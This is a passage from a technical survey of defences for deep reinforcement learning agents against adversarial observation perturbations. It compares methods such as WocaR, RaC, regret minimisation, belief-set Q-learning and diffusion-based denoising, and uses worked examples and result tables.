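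Zhang and colleagues report that training converged reliably in all their environments, though it usually took more steps with an attacker. Their checkpoints show that more training does not always make an agent more robust. Under the Robust Sarsa attack, the recurrent walker with the penalty scored 1,744 after 40% of training, 739 after 60% and 3,239 at the end. The hopper scored 3,181 after 80% and 2,244 at the end. These figures come from single agents and from an attack other than the one used in training, so they cannot prove that the agent and attacker were cycling.

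The 2025 paper also reports results from alternating training between a SAC agent and a PPO attacker. On three of the four robots, this agent was less robust than SAC with only the smoothness penalty. On Walker2d, its worst return was 1,343, compared with 5,180 for SAC with the penalty, even though it used more than four times as many steps. The paper suggests that this is because the equilibrium is hard to reach unless the agent and attacker improve at well-matched rates.

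### Overfitting to the training attacker

An agent trained against one attacker may learn to withstand only that attacker. Liang and colleagues noticed that a walker trained with PA-ATLA hopped on one leg, which they considered a possible sign of overfitting. The walker trained with their own method, WocaR, lowered its body instead, which looks more like a general way to keep balance.

However, an odd gait is weak evidence of overfitting, because hopping might be a good defence. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the PA-ATLA walker scored 2,248 under PA-AD, the kind of attack it had trained against, and at least 3,450 under every other attack. An agent that had overfitted to PA-AD should have scored higher under PA-AD than under the other attacks.

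Training with PA-ATLA made the hopper much better at withstanding PA-AD, the attack it had trained against, than SA-RL, which searches for perturbations differently. The hopper earned a reward of 2,521 under PA-AD and only 1,529 under SA-RL, even though PA-AD does more damage to an undefended hopper.

Liang and colleagues also point out that a learned attacker may never find the most damaging strategy. If it doesn't, the agent's return under attack is higher than its true worst-case return, so the agent looks safer than it is and doesn't train against the attacks it most needs to withstand. The most damaging attacker settings also depend on the agent. Andam and colleagues trained PA-AD with 432 settings against each of six defences and found that the most damaging 5% of settings for one defence overlapped little with those for another. ATLA keeps the attacker's settings fixed while the agent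 changes, so settings that produce a dangerous attacker early in training may produce a much weaker one later.

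## Optimising the worst-case return without training an attacker

Training an attacker takes extra episodes, and the attacker may still miss the most damaging strategy. Liang and colleagues argue that training can do without one. A perturbed observation harms the agent only through the action it causes, and the training program can use the policy's weights to compute which actions perturbations could cause. The agent learns from ordinary experience what each action leads to. Their method, WocaR (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), uses these possible actions and their learned consequences to estimate the worst-case value, and trains the policy to raise it.

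### The actions an attacker could cause

WocaR replaces the set of observations B(s) with a set of actions:

A_adv(s) = every action a for which π(ŝ) = a at some ŝ in B(s)

If the agent does not randomise, the set of observations and the set of actions give the same worst case, but the action set is far smaller. The worst case is the same because two observations that lead to the same action have the same effect on the return.

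Finding the exact set is too hard for a large network, so Liang and colleagues approximate it with convex relaxation. For a DQN, an action is in the set if the upper bound on its Q-value over B(s) is above the lower bound on every other action's Q-value. For a robot, the set is a box with a lower and an upper limit for each torque.

Suppose a driving agent in state s′ can steer left, go straight or steer right. The bounds on the Q-values are [2.0, 3.0] for left, [2.6, 3.4] for straight and [1.0, 2.2] for right. No attack can make the agent steer right, since 2.2 is below 2.6. An attack might make it steer left, so the set of possible actions under attack is {left, straight}.

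### The worst-attack backup

Alongside the policy, WocaR trains a second value network, the worst-attack critic Q_w. For each transition (s, a, r, s′), training moves

Q_w(s, a) towards r + γ · min Q_w(s′, a′)

where the minimum runs over the actions a′ in A_adv(s′). The DQN update has the same form, but with a maximum over all actions.

In the driving example, suppose the reward r is 1, γ is 0.9, and the critic currently values left at 4, straight at 9 and right, which leads to a crash, at −10. An attacker could make the agent go left in s′ but not right, so the target is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. If nobody attacked in s′, the agent would go straight and the target would be 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1.

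This calculation does not use an attacker. Old transitions stay usable when the policy changes, because the program only has to recompute A_adv(s′). Liang and colleagues prove that the update is a contraction and that it converges to the worst-case value when the action sets A_adv are exact.

### When the estimate is too low

Convex relaxation never leaves out an action that an attack could cause, but it may add others. Adding actions to the set can't raise the minimum, so the backup converges to a lower bound on the worst-case value. If a looser relaxation gave "right" an upper bound of 2.7, the set would include "right" and the target would fall from 4.6 to 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8, even if no observation in B(s′) makes the agent steer right.

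Such errors accumulate over an episode. If the extra actions lower the minimum by one point in every state, the estimate can be γ/(1 − γ) points too low, which is 99 points for γ = 0.99. In the extreme case, the set contains every action in every state, so the critic estimates the return of an agent that always takes the worst action. That estimate no longer improves when the policy becomes harder to fool. The extreme case is most likely when the budget is large or the network is very sensitive to its input, so WocaR raises the budget gradually during training and smooths the policy.

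The estimate is also too low for a policy that relies on randomness. The coin-flipping agent in the lamp example has a worst-case value of 5, but the estimate is 0 because it is the minimum over both buttons the agent might press.

The trained critic can also err in the other direction. It is a neural network fitted to ordinary experience, which may include few of the states that an attack would lead to. On robots, the 50-step gradient search may also miss the minimum over the box of torques. The critic can therefore guide training, but it cannot guarantee a worst-case return. On Walker2d and Ant, its estimates followed the same trend as the actual return under PA-AD, the strongest attack tested, but the two were on different scales, so the comparison cannot show whether the estimates were too high or too low.

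### Training the policy on the estimate

In the PPO version, WocaR adds κ · Q_w(s, a) to the advantage of each action, which makes actions that remain good under later attacks more probable. In the example of the two routes home, the agent becomes more likely to avoid the route past the bomb. The weight κ rises from 0 to 0.5 on Ant and to 0.8 on the other robots.

The third part of the method is a smoothness regulariser that counts some states more than others. Its weight for a state is

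w(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

where both the maximum and the minimum run over all actions. In Pong the weight is high when the ball is close to the agent's paddle and low when no action makes much difference. Smoothing also shrinks A_adv(s), which brings the worst-case value closer to the natural one.

The published code differs from this description. In their paper on adversarial importance sampling, Andam and colleagues report that it omits the state weights and computes the action sets with a budget of 0.01 for every robot, while the attacks in the tests had budgets between 0.05 and 0.15. An action set computed for a smaller budget can leave out actions that the real attacker could cause, so the lower-bound argument does not apply to that code.

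### Returns and training costs compared with PA-ATLA

Liang and colleagues compared WocaR with PA-ATLA, the strongest method that trains against a learned attacker. The table gives the natural return, then the lowest return under five attacks. PA-ATLA's full training took 5 million steps on each of the first three robots, compared with 2 million for WocaR. On Ant, it took 10 million steps, compared with 7.5 million for WocaR.

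| Robot | PA-ATLA, full training | PA-ATLA, as many steps as WocaR | WocaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 6,289 / 3,840 | 5,023 / 3,085 | 6,032 / 4,269 |
| Hopper | 3,449 / 1,529 | 3,429 / 1,458 | 3,616 / 2,390 |
| Walker2d | 4,178 / 2,248 | 3,047 / 1,987 | 4,156 / 2,722 |
| Ant | 5,469 / 2,986 | 4,533 / 1,765 | 5,596 / 3,164 |

WocaR had the higher return under attack on all four robots, though its lead over the fully trained agent on Ant is small compared with the variation between episodes. WocaR trained in 2.3 hours instead of 5.2 on Hopper, and 8.7 instead of 12.3 on Ant. In BankHeist, where both methods used A2C, WocaR scored 879 and PA-ATLA scored 757 under PA-AD with a budget of 3/255.

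The DQN version took 18 hours to train, about as long as RADIAL. In Road Runner, both scored over 44,000 without an attack. Under the PA-AD attack at 3/255, the DQN version scored 8,239 and RADIAL scored 1,290.

Liang and colleagues credit most of the improvement to the worst-case term, because WocaR without smoothing still did better than the ATLA methods on Hopper. Andam and colleagues found the opposite with their own implementation, in which WocaR without smoothing had a lowest return of −89 on HalfCheetah and 185 on Walker2d. The critic is probably of little use without a smooth policy.

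### Three penalties in three upper bounds

In a second paper from September 2026, the one on a unified view of regularisation, Andam and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for combining smoothing with the other methods. They bound the gap between the natural and the worst-case discounted return in three ways:

smoothing: gap ≤ α · D̄

RADIAL: gap ≤ −mean[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ) + α′ · D̄, with actions a drawn under attack

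WocaR: gap ≤ −mean[A_w(s, a)] / (1 − γ) + 2α · D̄, with actions a drawn without an attack

D̄ is the distance between the policy's action probabilities with and without the optimal attack, averaged over the states the policy visits when nobody attacks. A is the ordinary advantage, and A_w is the advantage when the attack continues afterwards. The constants are α = 2 · max|R| / (1 − γ)², which is the corrected constant from the SA-MDP bound, and α′ = 2γ · max|A| / (1 − γ)². Apart from PPO's clipping, the first term of the second bound is the RADIAL objective, and the first term of the third is the WocaR objective. All three bounds contain D̄, which the smoothness regulariser reduces.

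The first term of the RADIAL bound is the return lost through wrong actions in the states that the agent would have visited anyway, and the smoothness term covers the possibility that those actions lead it to other states. The lamp agent that presses the observed side with probability 0.6 loses 2 points under attack. The first term equals this loss exactly, because the next lamp does not depend on the button pressed. The smoothness term adds 21.6, so the RADIAL bound is 23.6, compared with 40 for the smoothing bound alone.

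The WocaR bound explains less than it seems to. By a standard identity, the mean of A_w divided by 1 − γ is the gap itself, so the inequality amounts to

gap ≤ −gap + 2α · D̄

This bound is the smoothing bound doubled and rearranged, and it is never tighter than the original. For the lamp agent it gives −2 + 80 = 78. Reducing its first term would require a larger gap, so the bound cannot explain why WocaR's objective helps.

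Another theorem in the same paper gives a better explanation by setting a lower bound on how much the worst-case return improves from one policy update to the next. The bound rises when the new policy favours actions with a high A_w under the old policy, and falls when the new policy is sensitive to perturbations. The theorem therefore supports using WocaR and smoothing together.

### A penalty weight that adjusts during training

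Instead of tuning a regulariser's weight λ by trial and error, Andam and colleagues state how much loss they will tolerate and let training set the weight. They call this family of methods RaC, for "robustness as a constraint". The training problem is to maximise the natural return J subject to

gap ≤ Δ, with Δ = η · |J of the current policy|

so η = 0.2 tolerates a loss of 20%. Since nobody can measure the gap directly, an upper bound C takes its place. RaC-SA uses the smoothing bound and RaC-Radial the RADIAL one. The policy maximises J − λ(C − Δ), and after each batch of experience the multiplier changes by

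λ ← max(0, λ + ν(C − Δ))

where ν is a learning rate. Suppose J is 300, η is 0.2 and ν is 0.001, so that Δ is 60. If C is 110, λ rises by 0.05. If C is 40, λ falls by 0.02. An ordinary regulariser corresponds to a λ that never changes.

C is so loose that RaC-SA can meet a tolerance of 20% only if D̄ is at most 0.001, because α is 20,000 for γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1. If D̄ is larger, λ rises to a preset cap and then acts as a fixed weight. To keep α from overwhelming the reward, Andam and colleagues rescale the constraint's gradient to the length of the return's gradient. They also replace the largest possible reward with the largest one in the current batch and drop the terms for the change between successive policies.

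With these approximations, a policy can lose more return under attack than the tolerance η it was trained with. The RaC-SA hopper policy, trained with a tolerance of 20%, lost over half its undiscounted return when attacked.

A third variant, RaC-Mono, requires the worst-case return not to fall from one update to the next. The table gives the natural return, then the lowest return across 2,328 learned attackers. The last row comes from the paper on importance sampling, which used the same training length, network and attackers.

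| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| RADIAL with smoothing | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| WocaR | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
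| WocaR with smoothing | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |
| Importance sampling | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

Adding smoothing raised the return of RADIAL and WocaR under attack on every robot, as the theory suggests. The adjustable weight helped less consistently. RaC-SA did much better than fixed-weight smoothing on two robots but not on Hopper, and RaC-Radial did worse than plain RADIAL on HalfCheetah.

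RaC's tolerance is easier to interpret than a penalty weight, but researchers still have to tune it. The RaC-SA result on HalfCheetah used a tolerance of 50%, while the Walker2d results for RaC-SA and RaC-Radial used 10%. Under the Robust Sarsa attack, RaC-Radial scored 4,680 on HalfCheetah with a tolerance of 20% but only 888 with 10%.

### Reweighting ordinary episodes

WocaR still has to train a critic. Adversarial importance sampling, or Advis, estimates the return under attack from the episodes that PPO has already collected. Importance sampling uses one policy's experience to estimate how another policy would perform. It gives more weight to episodes that the policy being evaluated would have produced more often.

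The lamp agent from the earlier example presses the observed side with probability 0.6. Under attack, it presses the correct side with probability 0.4. In 100 unattacked steps, it is right about 60 times and wrong about 40 times. Each correct press gets the weight 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, and each wrong one gets 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The weighted average reward is (60 × 0.67 × 1 + 40 × 1.5 × 0) / 100 = 0.4, which is what the agent earns per step under attack.

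For longer episodes, Andam and colleagues multiply the ratios:

weight at step t = product over steps k ≤ t of π_attacked(aₖ | sₖ) / π_old(aₖ | sₖ)

The attacked probabilities are the worst-case probabilities from RADIAL. There may be no single observation that produces all of them, and they may not add up to 1, so the estimate is only approximate for most tasks.

Products of many ratios are also unstable. Over 1,000 steps, a ratio of 0.99 at every step gives a weight of 0.00004, and a ratio of 1.01 gives about 21,000. Advis therefore computes the estimate over short windows of an episode, raises the budget gradually and, in two of its three estimators, divides by the sum of the weights. Short windows make the estimate more stable but capture less of the damage that builds up over a whole episode, and capturing that damage was one reason for estimating returns.

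Training can then maximise the estimated attacked return, minimise its squared difference from the natural return, or penalise it only when it falls below the natural return. None of these objectives was best on every robot. When Andam and colleagues tested each method without added smoothing, Advis had the highest attacked return on all three robots, but WocaR with smoothing did better than Advis on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. With similar batch sizes, Advis trained in 1.7 hours, compared with 2.2 for smoothing and 2.5 for WocaR.

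### Minimising regret

A policy that prepares for the worst case may give up a lot of reward when nobody attacks. Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2023), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, therefore minimise regret, which they define as the value of a policy without an attack minus its value under attack. (In decision theory, regret usually means the shortfall from the best available choice.) True regret depends on every possible attacker and has no Bellman equation that a DQN could use. They replace it with a sum of immediate losses:

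regret(z) = R(z, a) − min R(s, a) + γ · expected regret at the next observation

Here z is the observation, a is the policy's action, and the minimum runs over all true states s within the budget of z. Suppose a car's sensor reports a gap of 3 metres to the car in front, but the true gap could be 2 metres. Keeping speed earns 1 at 3 metres but −5 at 2 metres, so its immediate regret is 6. Braking earns 0.6 at 3 metres and 0.5 at 2 metres, so its immediate regret is 0.1. An agent that minimises the sum of these regrets learns to leave enough room for sensor errors.

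This calculation requires the reward in states the agent did not visit, which ordinary experience does not provide. It also leaves out delayed harm. In Pong, a wrong movement does not reduce the reward until the ball passes the paddle, so its immediate regret is zero.

Like a small D, low regret does not guarantee a high return, so Belaire and colleagues add a version that maximises value − β · regret. With exact regret, this equals (1 − β) times the natural value plus β times the attacked value. If β is 0.5, an action worth 100 without an attack and 40 under attack beats one worth 50 without an attack and 45 under attack, although minimising regret alone or maximising the worst-case value alone would favour the second. This version is less conservative because its objective includes the natural value, as WocaR's does.

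In the highway-driving example, more frequent successful attacks did not always do more damage. All agents scored about 22 without an attack. Attacks changed the RADIAL agent's action in only 5% of attempts, but its score fell to 4.2. RAD-PPO, the PPO version of the regret method, changed its action in 10% of attempts and scored 18. A third version, which also trains against simulated attackers, changed its action in 60% of attempts and still scored 20.1. The runs included only six to eight attempted attacks.

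The robot results are harder to trust because two papers report very different returns for PA-ATLA under random noise with the same budget. Belaire and colleagues report that noise with a budget of 0.15 cut PA-ATLA's return on HalfCheetah from 6,289 to 3,414, while RAD-PPO's fell only from 4,426 to 4,387. Liang and colleagues measured 6,215 for PA-ATLA at that budget.

The minimum in the regret formula treats the least favourable true state as certain, however unlikely it is. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, replace it with an average weighted by a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible true state. If the driver gives the 3-metre gap a probability of 80% and the 2-metre gap 20%, the expected reward for keeping speed is −0.2, and the immediate regret falls from 6 to 1.2. The method needs a reward model,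 another network for the accumulated error, and a sensible belief about the true state. It did not converge within 2 million steps when Andam and colleagues tried it.

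## Inferring the true state from a perturbed observation

A perturbed observation still contains information about the true state. If a robot's position sensor reads 5 metres and the attacker can shift the reading by at most 2 metres, the true position is between 3 and 7 metres. An agent can therefore estimate the true state from the observation before choosing an action. Recurrent agents trained against a learned attacker may do this implicitly, but their networks output only actions. Other methods compute the estimate explicitly, as a set of possible states, a probability distribution over them or a cleaned-up observation.

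### How movement narrows down the candidates

An agent cannot tell from a single observation which state within the attacker's budget is the true one, but it often can if it also uses the environment's dynamics. Suppose a robot moves one cell to the right per step along a row of ten cells, and the attacker can misreport its position by up to two cells.

| Step | True cell | Reported cell | Cells within the budget | Cells also consistent with earlier steps |
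|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 to 7 | 3 to 7 |
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 6 to 10 | 6 to 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 3 to 7 | 7 |

After the first move, the robot must be in one of the cells 4 to 8, and only 6, 7 and 8 are within two cells of the reported position. After the second move, these candidates become 7, 8 and 9, and only 7 is within two cells of the new reported position. An agent that used only the last observation would have five candidates.

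This attacker revealed its error by changing it. If it had reported every position two cells too far to the right, all five candidates would have moved together and the first move would have eliminated none of them. Only the end of the row would eventually help rule out candidates, because a robot in cell 10 cannot move any further. The history can correct an error only where the candidate states would lead to different observations.

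### Choosing the action with the best worst case

*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, by Xiaolin Sun and Zizhan Zheng (not the Sun and Zheng who developed PA-AD), applies this reasoning to DQN. The agent keeps a belief set M of possible true states. With ŝ for the perturbed observation, the set starts as B(ŝ₀), and after each action a it becomes

M_new = {states reachable from some state in M by action a} ∩ B(ŝ_new)

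If the agent knows the dynamics and the attacker stays within the budget, this set always contains the true state, however the attacker chooses its perturbations. To compute a probability distribution over states, the agent would have to assume how the attacker chooses them, because the probability of each observation depends on the attacker's rule, which the agent doesn't know.

The agent then takes the action a with the highest value of

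min over s in M of Q(s, a)

Suppose the robot has to pick up a parcel in cell 7. Lowering its arm there earns a reward of 10, lowering it anywhere else breaks the arm and earns −20, and moving on earns 3. With the belief set {6, 7, 8}, lowering the arm could earn −20, so the robot moves on. One step later the set is {7}, and the robot lowers the arm. Against the attacker with the constant error, the robot would never be sure it was in cell 7, so it would pass the parcel by. Pessimism prevents the damage, and a smaller belief set reduces the reward lost to pessimism.

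Unlike the agents in SA-DQN and WocaR, Sun and Zheng's agent also acts on perturbed observations during training, using the same rule. The drawback is that the agent becomes more cautious. The true state can be ε away from the observation and the imagined worst state ε away on the other side, so the agent may prepare for a state 2ε from the true one.

For a version without history, they also prove an upper bound on how much this caution can reduce the return, but the bound is of little use in practice. For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, a budget of 0.05 and rewards that change by at most 1 per unit of distance, the bound is at least 17, although no policy can earn more than 10. The Q-values may also fail to converge, because the policy and the attack change with every update.

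### Thirty guesses at a position

Computing the exact belief set is infeasible in a large or continuous environment. Sun and Zheng's BP-DQN therefore approximates it using a recurrent network with a particle filter, which maintains 30 weighted estimates of the hidden state and updates them after each observation. The 30 predicted states serve as the belief set. The network is trained on 30 episodes of random actions under random perturbations. With this approximation, the guarantee no longer holds, because the true state may not be among the predicted states.

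BP-DQN's test environment was a 10 × 10 map with walls, where each move covers 0.5 units. The reward is 200 for reaching gold, −50 for hitting a bomb and −1 for every step. The attacker knows the policy and the true state, and can shift each coordinate by up to 0.5 at every step. Under PA-AD at this budget, an ordinary DQN's return fell from 157 to −36, while BP-DQN earned 163 without an attack and 177 with one. BP-DQN's lowest return under any of the three attacks was 114. Each figure averages only ten episodes, with standard deviations above 100 in some cases, so the rise from 163 to 177 does not show that BP-DQN improves under attack. SA-DQN and WocaR earned 21 and −63 even without an attack, which means they had not learned the task properly, so outperforming them here is weak evidence that BP-DQN is more robust.

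The pessimistic agent and the network's predictions both seem to matter on this map. Under PGD with a budget of 0.5, the full method earned 176. An ordinary DQN acting on a single predicted state earned 46, and the pessimistic agent earned −71 when it used random states from B(ŝ) in place of the network's predictions. BP-DQN took about nine hours to train and processed 192 frames per second, compared with three hours and 607 frames per second for SA-DQN.

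### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

Tracking a belief over 84 × 84 images takes too much computation, but a defense can exploit the fact that perturbed images rarely look like anything the game could produce. In Pong, a white bar always has brightness 236 out of 255. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 15 shifts the bar's pixels to other values between 221 and 251, which never occur there in a real frame.

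Sun and Zheng's second method, DP-DQN, removes such traces with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove Gaussian noise from images in many small steps. DP-DQN starts from the perturbed frame, rather than from pure noise as image generators do, and takes only a few steps, which move the frame closer to the real ones in the training data. It uses no history. It produces four cleaned frames and picks the action whose worst-case value across them is highest. The table gives returns without an attack and under PA-AD with a budget of 15/255.

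| Agent | Pong, natural | Pong, attacked | Freeway, natural | Freeway, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 21 | −21 | 34 | 0 |
| SA-DQN | 21 | −20 | 30 | 0 |
| RADIAL | 21 | −19 | 33.4 | 21.6 |
| WocaR | 21 | −21 | 31.2 | 21.6 |
| DP-DQN | 19.9 | 19.3 | 28.8 | 28.8 |
| DP-DQN, fast version | 20.8 | 18.2 | 31.2 | 28.9 |

The attack barely lowered DP-DQN's score. WocaR scored 21.6 in Freeway with a policy that walks forward regardless of what is on the screen. The comparison somewhat favors DP-DQN, because SA-DQN and WocaR had trained against perturbations of at most 1/255, and BCL, whose agents had already withstood 25/255 in Pong, was not a baseline. Nearly all the protection in Pong came from the diffusion model. An ordinary DQN that acted on one cleaned frame scored 18.8 under the same attack, so pessimism added half a point.

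Sun and Zheng describe the method as independent of the budget, and they tested the same trained policy at all three budgets. But they ran 10 cleaning steps at the two smaller budgets and 30 at the largest. For the fast version in Pong, they also changed the settings between attacks, though a real defender would not know which attack to expect. They found that extra steps did not reduce the return in Freeway, so always using 30 may be reasonable for the slow version.

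Cleaning an observation takes many steps, so DP-DQN processed only 6.6 frames per second in Pong, compared with 502 for SA-DQN. The fast version uses a model that compresses many cleaning steps into one, and it processed 93 frames per second. Training took 43 to 50 hours in total, about as long as training WocaR.

Both methods also need clean training data. Sun and Zheng tried training the policies in an environment under attack, using clean data only for the belief and diffusion models. The fast DP-DQN's score in Freeway then fell from 28.9 to 23.6 at the largest budget. BP-DQN's score on the map fell from 177 to 13 under PA-AD, although Sun and Zheng describe the losses as small.

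### DMBP: denoising with the help of past states

DMBP (diffusion model-based predictor; Yang and Xu, 2024) uses a diffusion model and the agent's history to clean each observation before the policy receives it, and leaves the policy itself unchanged. It is designed for offline reinforcement learning, where the agent cannot practise under attack because it learns from a fixed set of recordings and never acts during training.

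In training, the program takes a true state s from the recordings and adds Gaussian noise ξ:

x = √ᾱ · s + √(1 − ᾱ) · ξ

where ᾱ is close to 1 when the noise is weak. A network predicts ξ from x, the agent's last action and the preceding states. Subtracting the predicted noise gives the estimate

s̄ = (x − √(1 − ᾱ) · ξ_predicted) / √ᾱ

If ᾱ = 0.96, the true joint angle is 1.00 and the noise is 0.5, then x is about 1.08. Predicting the noise exactly gives back the true angle, while predicting 0.4 gives 1.02. In use, DMBP starts from the perturbed observation and repeats the correction at decreasing noise levels. Yang and Xu keep all these levels low because the observation is already near the true state. Because the procedure is partly random, DMBP runs it 50 times in parallel at every step and averages the results.

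DMBP uses past states to exploit the dynamics, but at test time it has only its own estimates of them, so an error in one estimate distorts the next. If each step added an error of 0.01 and passed on 90% of the previous error, the total would settle at 0.1. If it passed on 105%, the total would exceed 26 after a hundred steps. Training a network only on correct histories would not teach it to limit the share of error it passes on.

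Yang and Xu therefore train on sequences of several steps. For the first step, the network receives the true past states. For each later step, its own reconstructions replace the most recent true states, so it learns to correct an observation even when its record of the past is slightly wrong. The loss adds up the prediction errors over the whole sequence, and they call it non-Markovian because it depends on more than one step.

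They report large gains for several offline algorithms under random noise and adversarial attacks. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) later tested DMBP with PPO agents in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*. On a highway-driving task, the maximal action difference attack cut the undefended agent's score from 23.3 to 2.7, while the agent with DMBP scored 22.5 without an attack and 16.8 with one. In Pong, PGD at 1/255 lowered the undefended agent's score from 21 to −21, while the defended agent still scored 20.8.

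DMBP assumes clean recordings and deals only with perturbations at test time, as *ADG* (2025) notes. According to *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025), it also needs the true initial state, and the number of diffusion steps must be set by hand for each type and strength of noise. That paper studies observations with an unknown offset, like the one created by the attacker who always reports the robot two cells too far to the right. Its method uses a forecasting model to estimate the offset, then subtracts it before DMBP cleans up the rest.

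Other filters require less computation. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (2025) averages the outputs of three: a small network that compresses and reconstructs the observation, a projection onto the main directions of variation in the data, and added random noise. The paper tests this defence against FGSM, an attack too weak to show how the filters would perform against an attacker who optimises against them.

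### Guessing the state an attacker would want to hide

The 2024 paper by Belaire and colleagues uses a probability distribution where Sun and Zheng use a set. It defines the adversarial counterfactual error as

V(ŝ) − U(b)

Here V(ŝ) is the return the agent would expect if the observation were true and nobody attacked, and U(b) is its expected return under attack, given its belief b about the true state. Training minimises a running sum of the immediate differences in reward, the belief-weighted form of regret from the example of the car and the uncertain gap. The sum differs from the full error by at most

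γKΞ / (1 − γ)

where K is the highest value of any state and Ξ limits how much the attack changes the distribution of the next observation. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, this can reach 9,900 · Ξ, so it is informative only if Ξ is below about 0.01. In a deterministic game, any change to the next frame makes Ξ equal to 1. The theorem therefore gives little support to the approximation in the games on which they tested it.

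The belief comes from a guess about the attacker's motives. An attacker gains most by hiding states in which the agent would have acted very differently. In the simpler version, A2B, each candidate state s near the observation gets a weight proportional to

exp( KL divergence between π(s) and π(ŝ) )

For three candidates with divergences of 0, 0.5 and 2, the probabilities are 10%, 16% and 74%. The observation itself always has a divergence of 0, so A2B gives it the lowest probability of being the true state. It would be strange for an agent to act on this belief when nobody is attacking, but the PPO version uses it only to compute a penalty during training. The finished policy acts directly on what it observes and needs no extra computation.

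The other version, A3B, also estimates whether an attacker in state s would have chosen this observation. It simulates an attack from s and divides the divergence that ŝ causes by the divergence that the simulated attack causes. The state s is a plausible origin if this ratio is near 1 and an unlikely one if it is near 0. Each state's weight is the exponential of its ratio. If the simulated attack is the strongest available, the ratios lie between 0 and 1, so the weights differ by a factor of at most 2.7. A3B therefore cannot come close to ruling out a state, whereas two steps of movement did for the robot in the row of cells.

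Belaire and colleagues tested both versions against the maximal action difference (MAD) attack with a budget of 0.15 and ten-step PGD with a budget of 0.1. Each score is an average over five trained policies. On Walker2d, an ordinary PPO agent's score fell from 4,621 to 680 under MAD and 730 under PGD. The A3B agent scored 5,341 without an attack, 5,025 under MAD and 5,292 under PGD. Its score fell more on Ant, from 5,580 to 4,071. In Pong, it scored at least 20.8 in every test.

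The agents also held up better than the other methods compared against PA-AD, which plans further ahead than these two attacks. But Belaire and colleagues still regard all existing defences as vulnerable to attackers with a long enough horizon. They suggest estimating the belief from several observations, since A2B and A3B use only the current one.

### Attacks that the estimator accepts as real

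An estimator gives the attacker a new target. Sun and Zheng assume the attacker knows the agent's policy, but the PGD attack they use in training is computed against the Q-network's preferred action and does not account for the belief network or diffusion model in front of it. They leave attacks that manipulate the belief as an open problem.

Sun, Liu and colleagues, a group that includes both of them, took up this problem with an attack called SHIFT. Their threat model gives the attacker the policy, all the defences and the true state at every step. SHIFT has no pixel budget. Instead, it uses its own diffusion model to generate a believable false frame:

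1. The model, trained on clean episodes, generates a next frame that fits a given history.
2. The gradient of the agent's Q-function steers the frame towards one that makes the agent choose a bad action for the true state.
3. A second network, trained to recognise unrealistic frames, pulls the result back towards real ones.

SHIFT-O uses the true history, so it might remove a pedestrian from an otherwise correct street scene. SHIFT-I uses the history the agent observed, including false frames, and can show a car already past the crossing when the real one is still approaching. The table gives returns when SHIFT attacks at every step.

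| Defence | Pong, SHIFT-O | Pong, SHIFT-I | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −21 | −21 | 1.2 | 12.2 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 | −21 | 21.8 | 10.6 |
| DMBP | −14.0 | −20.6 | 22.0 | 19.2 |

In the same tests, DP-DQN scored 29 in Freeway under PA-AD at 15/255. Under SHIFT-I, both defended agents did worse than a policy that ignores the screen and walks forward, which scores about 21.6. SHIFT can get past the denoiser without clever optimisation because a denoiser moves unrealistic frames towards realistic ones, and SHIFT's frames already look realistic.

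The difference between the two versions fits the robot example. A pedestrian who vanishes between two frames contradicts the history. Under SHIFT-O in Pong, DMBP, which uses history, kept somewhat more of its return than DP-DQN, which does not, though the two did equally badly in Freeway. SHIFT-I produces a false history without contradictions, and under it DMBP's advantage in Pong almost disappeared. A single true observation could expose the deception, but an agent under constant attack never receives one.

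Moving the ball in Pong changes some pixels by far more than 15/255, so these results do not refute the earlier ones. DP-DQN still achieves good returns within the 15/255 budget, at least against attacks that do not optimise against the denoiser. SHIFT is also hard to carry out. It needs a separate diffusion model for each environment. Sun, Liu and colleagues tuned the attack's strength for different games and defences, and each false frame took about 0.2 seconds to generate on their workstation.

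## Attackers with memory and defences that adapt

SHIFT-I could deceive agents that check each observation against the past because its false frames agreed with one another. Most defences prepare for an attacker whose perturbations are limited in size but need not be related, so their direction can reverse at every step. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, consider this unrealistic. Under the standard model, a wind blowing hard to the southeast could blow just as hard to the northwest a moment later, while real wind tends to keep its direction. An agent trained for such reversals may be too cautious and still be unprepared for perturbations that keep the same direction.

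Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, question a different assumption, that the agent should prepare only for the most damaging attacker. A real attacker may have to get past well-protected sensors, so its attacks may be rare or weak. The optimal attack is also hard to learn, even for researchers. A policy built for the optimal attack can earn less reward than it could have when the actual attack is milder.

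### Perturbations that change slowly

Let pₜ be the perturbation at step t, so that the agent observes sₜ + pₜ. A temporally coupled attacker has to respect two limits:

‖pₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖ ≤ ε̄

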